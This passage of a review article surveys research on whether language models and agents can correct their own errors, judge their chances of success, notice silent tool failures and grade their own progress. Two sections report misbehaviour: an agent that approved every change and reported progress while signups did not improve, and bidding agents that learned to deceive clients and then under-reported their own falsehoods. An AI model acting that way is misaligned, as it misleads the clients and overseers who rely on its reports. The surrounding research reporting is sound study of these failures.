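On average, people improved on all three tasks. Their accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on a maths task that asked them to match a given answer to one of four explanations. They also did slightly better on questions about the order of events and guessed the star ratings of film reviews more accurately. The five models' accuracy on the maths task changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points, and four of them got slightly worse. All five got worse at guessing film ratings. Claude's mean squared error, for example, rose from 1.59 to 2.06.

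Tao and colleagues then tested whether seeing the first answer had helped. They ran each task ten times with the first answer visible and ten times with the model starting afresh. Review did significantly worse than a fresh start in six of the 15 combinations of model and task, and better in one (Claude on the order-of-events task). The other eight showed no clear difference. They call this "conditioned re-generation", meaning that the model produces another answer influenced by the first, without working out what was wrong with it. On the maths task, the models' revised explanations also moved closer to the ones they typically gave when starting afresh, while people's did not.

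Part of the damage came from the instructions, under which the models had to agree or disagree with an answer attributed to "another annotator". That wording may invite changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer film ratings and did less harm, though still some. Newer models also did worse after review on the maths task, where GPT-5-mini lost 0.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 1.1.

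Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no new information. But people who revised their own answers had no new information either. A second attempt gives more time to work on the question, and people seem to have used that time better than models did.

In the same study, the models had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the maths task, where they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. This didn't raise their scores much because a changed answer can still be wrong, which suggests that detecting errors isn't always the main difficulty. On the film ratings, however, some models changed accurate and inaccurate guesses about equally often.

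Tao and colleagues next told the models which of their maths answers were wrong. Each question had four options, so guessing randomly among the remaining three would correct a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, but GPT-4o did no better than chance, and Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%. Those last two models, at least, had trouble correcting errors even when told which answers were wrong.

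Small models struggle to correct their mistakes even with much more help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models the right answer to each question they had got wrong and asked them to write a hint that didn't reveal it. When the models tried the questions again with their own hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points.

Part of the reason may be that models misdiagnose their errors and then spend their next attempts fixing the wrong thing. Zhou told an 8-billion-parameter model when its answer was wrong and made it choose one of five causes before trying again. In 96 of 100 cases, it first blamed the format of the answer. Its final accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when it could reflect in its own words.

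### Training a model to correct itself

All these experiments relied on prompts, but developers can also train a model to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score on competition maths fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it was asked to review its answers.

Even after the model was trained on examples of its own successful corrections, its accuracy still fell by 14.2 points when it reviewed its answers. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same prevented most of this drop, but the model then hardly revised anything. In a related method, which paired wrong answers with right ones, the same addition stopped both harmful and useful changes. Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained on a fixed set of old mistakes got better at correcting those but worse at correcting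 the new ones it made itself.

Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts in two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This stops it from learning to give its best answer first and then repeat it. In the second stage, the model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus if the second improves on the first.

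The trained model's score rose 4.4 points when it reviewed its answers, while the original model's fell 11.2. In one successful correction, the trained model was finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7 and first answered 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. The training used an answer key, but the model didn't see it during the test, so this still counts as intrinsic self-correction.

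### Checking within a single answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers usually train them by rewarding correct final results. As they reason, they often check their work and change direction, or backtrack, with the word "wait" as the most familiar sign. They can therefore review their work without a separate prompt.

How often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of what it has learned. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs in *Inherited, Not Invented*, all starting from models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the models still almost never wrote it. Models mostly picked up the word from training text that already contained it.

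In a model that does write "wait", the word can still help indicate whether there is an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3, an open model, half-finished solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the faulty cases and 25.4% of the sound ones. Its d′, a measure of how well it told the two apart, rose from 0.77 before the training to about 1.29, but it also wrote "wait" more often in sound solutions than it had before.

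Reasoning models often recheck an answer without correcting it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They marked each point where a solution reached a possible answer and examined what followed. In over 90% of cases, the model's next answer left the result unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of these checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

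Examples with a lot of checking are still useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after either the first or the sixth possible answer, with the same total amount of text. Final accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longer solutions, but only 0.3 points of that gain came from better checking, and the rest came from better first answers.

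Kang and colleagues counted only the checks that follow a complete answer, so their count leaves out errors that a model catches before that point. *Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two uses of "wait". The word tends to introduce another line of reasoning if it comes before the probability of the answer jumps, and usually introduces a double-check if it comes after.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analysed long solutions to problems from a mathematics competition and found that the timing of backtracking also matters. Correct solutions to the 2024 problems typically first reached a moderate level of backtracking after about 2,000 words, and wrong ones after about 3,000. Wrong solutions also tended to keep backtracking for longer. Early backtracking may therefore be ordinary error correction, while repeated changes late in a solution are more often a sign that the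 model is stuck.

Evidence about changes of strategy is harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million solutions for points where a model switched approach, and found such shifts in about 6% of solutions. On maths problems, a small Qwen model was right in 14.4% of solutions with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Shifts might be more common on hard problems, and a statistical adjustment for the problem left a gap of about 8 percentage points. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the shifts did harm, because a model may be more likely to switch approach when its solution has already gone wrong.

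By contrast, accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6% when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer again after a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the models started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 66%.

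The clearest sign of useful backtracking comes from models that reason in their activations without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which of four options such a model favoured at each step. The model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and it was more accurate in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model seems to be correcting a superficial first guess, though only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer.

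### Which tasks gain from review

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models from four families on puzzles, exam questions and word games. Reviewing their answers improved the models' average score on every benchmark, with the largest gains on a logic puzzle called SAT. In SAT, the model receives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and must set each letter to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's SAT score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

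Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each type of question in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it needed. Review helped more on types with higher ratings for ease of checking (correlation 0.65) or reasoning (0.54). It helped little or not at all on types rated low on both, such as film recommendations. In Codenames, a word game in which many clues might work, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

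But even when a task is easy to check, the model still has to carry out the check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the Game of 24 in *Beyond Output Critique*. A player must combine four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. Yet when DeepSeek-R1 criticised and rewrote its answers using the Self-Refine method, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%.

The published counts make it possible to compare these results using the formula:

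| Model and task | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, expert exam questions (Stav and colleagues) | 16.5% | 52% | 19% | 23.5% |
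| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 (Wan and colleagues) | 84.7% | 45% | 33% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash before SCoRe, competition maths (Kumar and colleagues) | 52.6% | 30% | 10% | 41.4% |

When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reviewed its answers to the expert questions, it changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose seven points because it had so few right answers to begin with. Some of its corrections may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. Stav and colleagues also compared review only with giving a single answer, so their results don't show whether review would do better than a vote among several independent answers.

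Wan and colleagues got better results when the model first restated the task, listing its variables and rules, and then wrote a new solution from that description. In the Game of 24, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 38.8% to 87.8%, while ordinary criticism of its answers left it at 38.8% or lower. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point from the new method, but ordinary criticism had lowered its score by 33 points. The benefit may come mostly from having a better plan for a fresh attempt. That would fit Tao and colleagues' finding that models tend to answer the question again when asked to revise.

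Open-ended work has fewer definite checks, even when the rules are clear. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed one correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and couldn't copy a known test question. Only 59 of the first 256 attempts (23%) were valid. The models then learned which ones had failed, explained the failures and tried again, which raised the average pass rate to 44%. The rate couldn't fall, because valid questions stayed in the count. When a new attempt failed, it broke the same rule in about 85% of cases, often just after the model had explained what to avoid. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others.

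## Can an agent judge its own ability and progress?

Besides checking finished work for errors, an agent has to judge whether it will succeed in order to decide whether to accept a task, continue one that is going badly or hand it to a person. On long tasks, it may have to judge dozens of times whether its latest change made things better.

### Calibration and the price of overconfidence

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two qualities of such predictions, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is how reliably it gives higher estimates to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.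 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks and always estimates a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. If p is the stated probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is the average of (p − y)² over all tasks. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success on a task scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

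The score also rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of success is q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the agent says, and the second is zero only if p equals q, so the agent does best by stating its true chance. An agent that always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, which makes that score a useful benchmark.

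Poor calibration leads to bad decisions. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a failed one costs 3, perhaps because someone has to repair the damage. An agent that succeeds with probability p gains on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. An agent that says 90% expects to gain 0.6 per attempt, so it accepts the task. If it really succeeds 60% of the time, it loses 0.6 per attempt on average. Another agent with exactly the same skill that says 60% declines the task and loses nothing.

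### Predictions before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. The researchers chose jobs that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, and it could see how its earlier jobs had turned out.

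Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier, accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

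Newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, the small model Tmax-9B by 22, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. All three lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

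On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated that they had an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimate was reasonable for a strong model like GLM-5.2, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B seems to have judged the task without allowing for its own limits.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared predictions made before and after the work. Their agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, first from the task and the existing code, and later from the finished solution. In another version, they told this copy to look for bugs before estimating. It could read files but couldn't run the code. The table shows the average estimates, with Brier scores in brackets.

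| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after reading the solution | Estimate after hunting for bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.33) | 73% (0.40) | 61% (0.31) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.77) | 77% (0.65) | 62% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.34) | 61% (0.36) | 47% (0.26) |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 these models would have earned by saying 50% every time.

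Reading the solution gave the models much more information but didn't help them tell successes from failures. AUROC was slightly lower afterwards for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance that a planned change to a web browser would work, because it might get the exact name of a setting wrong. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a solution that looked plausible but failed.

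Looking for bugs sometimes exposed faults that a normal review had missed. One normal reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct because it matched the surrounding code. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the new field out of the output and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to look for bugs lowered confidence in good and bad solutions almost equally (by 11 and 12 points), so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked about as well. Gemini and Claude lost more confidence in bad solutions than in good ones, which suggests that they were finding real faults, although the sample was too small to be sure.

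### Do predictions improve as the work goes on?

An agent's estimate of whether it will succeed does not always improve as it works, even though it has seen the files, tried some commands and perhaps met an unexpected error. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software tasks. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Their ability to tell these tasks apart improved at first, then fell below its starting level as their confidence in the failing runs caught up.

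Kaddour and colleagues instead found that confidence fell. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The drop was about as large in successful runs as in failed ones, so it did little to predict the outcome. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Kaddour and colleagues also questioned a separate copy of the model that read the run, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the task. In both studies, the estimates changed considerably without becoming reliably more informative.

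*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for one type of work, answering obscure questions through long web searches. At the end of a run, the agents' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. The agents were 77% confident on average at that point, but 31% of the runs succeeded.

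For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and was 70% confident, then 65%. It abandoned that search and looked for the Nobel laureate instead, and its confidence fell to 60%. When it abandoned that search too and combined the clues, its confidence fell to 55%. The combined search led it to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%.

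Such changes of direction are common. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. Command-line work allows fewer of them, because a command can alter files and a bad early step may keep causing trouble. The halfway AUROC on command-line tasks was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, which fits this explanation.

These results affect when an agent should act on low confidence. Li and colleagues compared pausing to reflect whenever confidence drops below 80% with finishing the run and restarting if final confidence is below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models and on all three benchmarks. Restarting helped even though final confidence averaged 65%, far above the success rate. A restart rule only has to identify the weaker runs, and poorly calibrated confidence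 scores can still do that.

### Training an agent to predict its own failures

Unlike MUSE by Valiente and Pilly, the models that made these predictions were not specially trained to do so. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state its confidence with every action.

The agent attempted each simulated household task six times. The final outcome of an attempt, Y, became the label for every step in it, and the confidence c stated at each step earned a reward of

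1 − (c − Y)²,

with further terms for the task result, the format of the reply and the spread of the confidence values. Because this part of the reward is the Brier score turned upside down, the agent earns most by stating its true chance. Hathidara grouped the predictions into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and actual success. The gap fell from 0.42 before training to below 0.12, and the agent remained just as good at the tasks.

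Most of the improvement came from learning which tasks were hard. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task. An agent could therefore use its confidence to decide whether to decline a task, but would get little warning that an attempt at a normally manageable one had gone wrong.

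Hathidara also found that such tests can overstate how well an agent judges its own progress. In recorded runs from three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the reply predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. In two of the three, it did at least as well as the trained agent's confidence. After a correction for both factors, the trained agent's confidence still helped somewhat to predict success, while the untrained model's was close to guessing. Without that correction, an agent can appear to know how its work is going when it has mainly learned that long runs tend to fail.

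### Recognising an impossible task

An agent may be given a task that nobody could complete. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered solvable tasks to make them impossible or contradictory. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent was supposed to formally abandon the task and give the correct reason, without inventing a result.

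An agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%) but met all the requirements in only 26 (40.6%). These figures may exaggerate the gap between recognising an obstacle and acting on it, because an agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason also counted as a failure. Even so, recognising that a task was impossible didn't guarantee a suitable response.

Chen and colleagues then searched automatically for changes to the harness that would make the agent stop when it should. On the tasks used for the search, the share of fully correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a similar search on customer-service tasks that rewarded only caution, correct responses to impossible requests stayed at 25% on new tasks, while success on solvable requests fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. When the search also rewarded completing solvable tasks, success on them stayed at 59.4%. The customer-service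 figures come from one run of each of 32 tasks.

### When an agent grades its own progress

An agent might spend weeks on work with no natural end, such as attracting more users to a website, and decide after each change whether to keep it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, use the term "progress mirage" for cases where such an agent reports steady progress while nothing improves. They describe a web service whose agent judged its own work for six weeks and approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but the rules rewarded new analysis, so it could count this discovery as progress.

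That was a single case, so Park and Choi built an experiment around it. They gave an agent a small website and asked it to increase signups. It could change the layout, the text and the steps a visitor had to complete. A simulator then calculated signups from four features: whether the page had a clear start button, the size of the page, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. The simulator ran on a separate network, and checks before every run confirmed that the agent couldn't reach it, so the agent could raise the count only by changing the site.

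Park and Choi kept the agent the same and compared three evaluators. Each run had six rounds. In each round the agent proposed a change, which was undone if the evaluator rejected it. The first evaluator was the agent itself. The second was a stronger language model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the signup figures. It was instructed to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. The third accepted a change only if the simulator showed a rise in signups. Each evaluator judged 18 changes over three runs.

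| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Real improvements rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent itself | 18 of 18 | 56% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model reading the work | 9 of 18 | 44% | 37.5% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The signup figures are averages over three runs, and signups started at an average of about 33. Across all three groups, the agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but signups stayed the same or fell after 56% of them.

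One run in which the agent evaluated its own changes shows how this happened. In the first three rounds, it removed unnecessary steps, rewrote the page with a clear button and dropped a verification step, and signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial. These are all standard marketing advice, but each slightly lowered signups, which ended at 91. The agent accepted all six changes, so its verdicts were right only while obvious faults remained.

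The stronger model was a better judge. It rejected 6 of the 10 useless or harmful changes, but also 3 of the 8 good ones. It approved adding a short piece of customer praise above the button because the praise would add no clutter, and signups fell by 10. This reasoning was sensible, but the files contained no evidence of how visitors would respond.

Park and Choi next gave the agent a task with a written specification that anyone could check by reading the files: the page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same stronger model now accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected every change that didn't. The agent's own verdict was no more useful than before, and half the changes it accepted achieved nothing, because it approved its work without comparing it with the specification.

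They also tested whether the third evaluator helped by giving the agent useful numbers. Final signups averaged 110 when the evaluator returned only "accepted" or "rejected", close to the 113 with full figures, so most of the benefit seems to come from filtering out bad changes.

This is a pilot study in a preliminary draft, with one agent, one judging model and three short runs per evaluator. The zero in the bottom row follows from the evaluator's rule and isn't a finding. Park and Choi originally planned to count an accepted change as this type of error only if it had exactly no effect, but they later included harmful changes too. Under the original definition, none of the evaluators would have made this type of error on the signup task.

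The simulator is the biggest limitation, because its designers decided which features attract visitors and the judge couldn't learn their choices. Park and Choi reply that real websites pose much the same problem, citing reports that around two thirds of the ideas experts find plausible either don't help or do harm in online experiments. That makes the direction of the result believable, but the percentages apply only to this simulator.

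### Agents that deny their own falsehoods

Self-assessment can also fail when an agent can gain from a false statement. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each knew its true skills, costs and deadlines, but the client saw only what the agents said. After a round of bidding, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. Some agents received no guidance on how to improve, some had to favour honesty, and others misleading tactics.

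Ying and colleagues then asked the agents to identify their own deceptive statements, and compared their answers with those of a GPT-4o auditor that had access to the truth. Recall, the share of deceptive statements that the agents identified, was 1.00 for every model after unguided or honesty-guided reflection. After deception-guided reflection, it fell to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max. Precision stayed at 1.00, so the agents never labelled an honest statement as deceptive.

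Lying alone doesn't explain the drop, because after unguided reflection Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its turns and still admitted to all of it. Ying and colleagues describe the change as self-deception, in which agents come to see false claims as "strategic necessities". But an agent instructed to mislead may also mislead the person asking about its honesty. Low recall with perfect precision fits either explanation, so the experiment shows that the agents stopped reporting some of their falsehoods, but not whether they could still recognise them. The experiment also checked the agents' reports against another language model's judgements, which may have missed subtle cases.

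### Why self-assessments go wrong

One suspected cause of overconfidence is that models prefer their own output. Park and Choi cite work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models can recognise text they wrote, and that those better at recognising it also favour it more. Kaddour and colleagues looked for this bias by having models judge each other's code on 25 tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Some of that gap may have been justified, since GPT's solutions succeeded more often in the main experiment. Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models overestimated their own and each other's solutions, so self-preference can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

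Shared errors are harder to remove. If an agent wrongly believes that testimonials always attract customers, a copy of the same model will probably approve its testimonials for the same reason. Different models can also share mistakes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence when they make the same kind of mistake.

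Sometimes the evaluator lacks the information it needs, as the stronger model did on the signup task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that extra reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores, while extra information reduced the error. A reviewer from another developer might help with self-preference and some shared errors, but it would have no more information about how many visitors signed up.

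### Where self-grading works

If an agent's work contains all the evidence of success, grading it can be easy and accurate. The stronger model's perfect record on the written specification shows this on a small scale, and review helped with logic puzzles for a similar reason. Park and Choi accept that such tasks don't need a separate measurement system. They also cite a study in which a language model was very good at spotting cheating by reading coding agents' work, and hidden tests added little.

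The evaluator still has to check the result. Suvarna and colleagues gave models records of 32 attempts at each task, including the commands' output, and asked them to pick one that had succeeded. Choosing at random would have succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge 85%. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, reached 54.2%. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was. The models judged from the text alone. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting them write and run their own tests to see whether they can then check results properly.

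Judging changes by measured outcomes also has weaknesses. Real signups arrive slowly and vary by chance, so a rule that demands an immediate rise could reject good changes and harmless maintenance. The measure can also be too narrow. In Park and Choi's experiment, removing the email verification step counted as an improvement because signups rose. The stronger model had rejected such a change, reasoning that it would only add unverified accounts, and it might well have been right on a real website.

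## Do agents notice when a tool fails or returns a wrong result?

An agent that checks its work against a test result or a database depends on a tool to return accurate information, and tools fail in two main ways. An explicit fault returns an error message, such as "Request timed out". A silent fault returns a plausible but wrong result without warning.

Real services often fail without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven of the databases answered at least one as if nothing were wrong. Many ignored a search condition whose name they didn't recognise and counted every record, which made one count 691 times too large.

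### How fault injection works

Researchers can't wait for tools to fail by chance, so they cause the failures themselves. They place a layer of code, called a wrapper, between the agent and its tools. The wrapper passes calls through normally until a chosen point, then breaks one and records what the agent does next.

Kraishan used this method in simulated environments that included a file system, a travel booking service and a trading account. The wrapper shifted numbers by 20% to 60%. Suppose an account holds $1,000 and the user asks the agent to move half of it into savings. The agent requests the balance, and the wrapper changes the answer to $1,400, 40% too high. If the agent uses that figure, it transfers $700 instead of $500. The account has enough money to cover the transfer, so no error message appears.

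Kraishan scored four things separately:

- **Noticing:** the agent treats the result as a problem, for example by writing that $1,400 doesn't fit a balance it saw earlier.
- **Replanning:** its next action differs from the call that the wrapper broke.
- **Recovery:** the run ends in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, here with $500 in savings.
- **Repetition:** after the fault, the agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row.

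These scores can be misleading when a fault is silent. The wrapper breaks only one call, so the agent's best response is to request the balance again, but an identical request doesn't count as replanning. Transferring $700 does count, because it is a different action. If the user had only asked how much was in the account, an agent that answered "$1,400" would be counted as having recovered, since the account is unchanged.

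### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks. Each task ran under five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call, and a silently altered value. Repeats and a set of runs with a different prompt brought the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

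| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents treated 91.3% of explicit faults as problems, and the rate was almost the same for all three kinds. The same rough calculation gives a d′ of about 1.98 for explicit faults, compared with 0.84 for silent ones. Agents therefore react to wrong values to some extent, but much less reliably than to error messages.

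A language model read what the agent wrote after each call and judged whether it had noticed a fault, without being told whether there had been one. The model agreed with a human on 85.9% of a sample of 92 trials, which is good enough for a gap this large. Finer distinctions are less reliable. Kraishan had planned a separate category for agents that notice an anomaly and explain it away, but dropped it because the human and the model often disagreed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two automated judges also had trouble labelling agents' behaviour consistently. Their agreement was only 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 when they checked final answers against the truth.

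The recovery scores also need a baseline, because language models choose their words partly at random. Two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout ended in the same state as a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, and the difference of about four points could be due to chance. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The baseline varied widely between models, from 41.7% to 84.4%.

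Agents often called the same tool several times after a fault, but they usually changed the details of the request. They made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials.

When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the problem, though this link weakened after a further adjustment for the model. Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These overall rates mix different faults, and silent ones were both harder to notice and fairly easy to recover from.

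### More reasoning and reminders to check

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek or Qwen3). The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a value. That is plausible, but the replanning score also gives credit to an agent that notices nothing and simply moves on to its next step. The Qwen pair accounts for much of both differences. In the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule about reasoning models.

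Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of silent faults without this instruction and 59.6% with it.

Newer models have the same weakness as these six, none of which was among the strongest of late 2026. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on work from an e-commerce platform. They stopped recorded runs at 167 important intermediate results, gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure, and let it continue. In one example, a user mostly watches local football, but a tool labels the user's main interest as "blockchain" because one video mentioned digital tokens for fans.

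The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when given the correct value, 51% to 56% after an obvious failure, and 28% to 40% after a silent one. They noticed only 21% to 34% of the silent errors. That is lower than Kraishan's figure, but Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent also tried to address it. Their agents were also given a history that they had not produced themselves.

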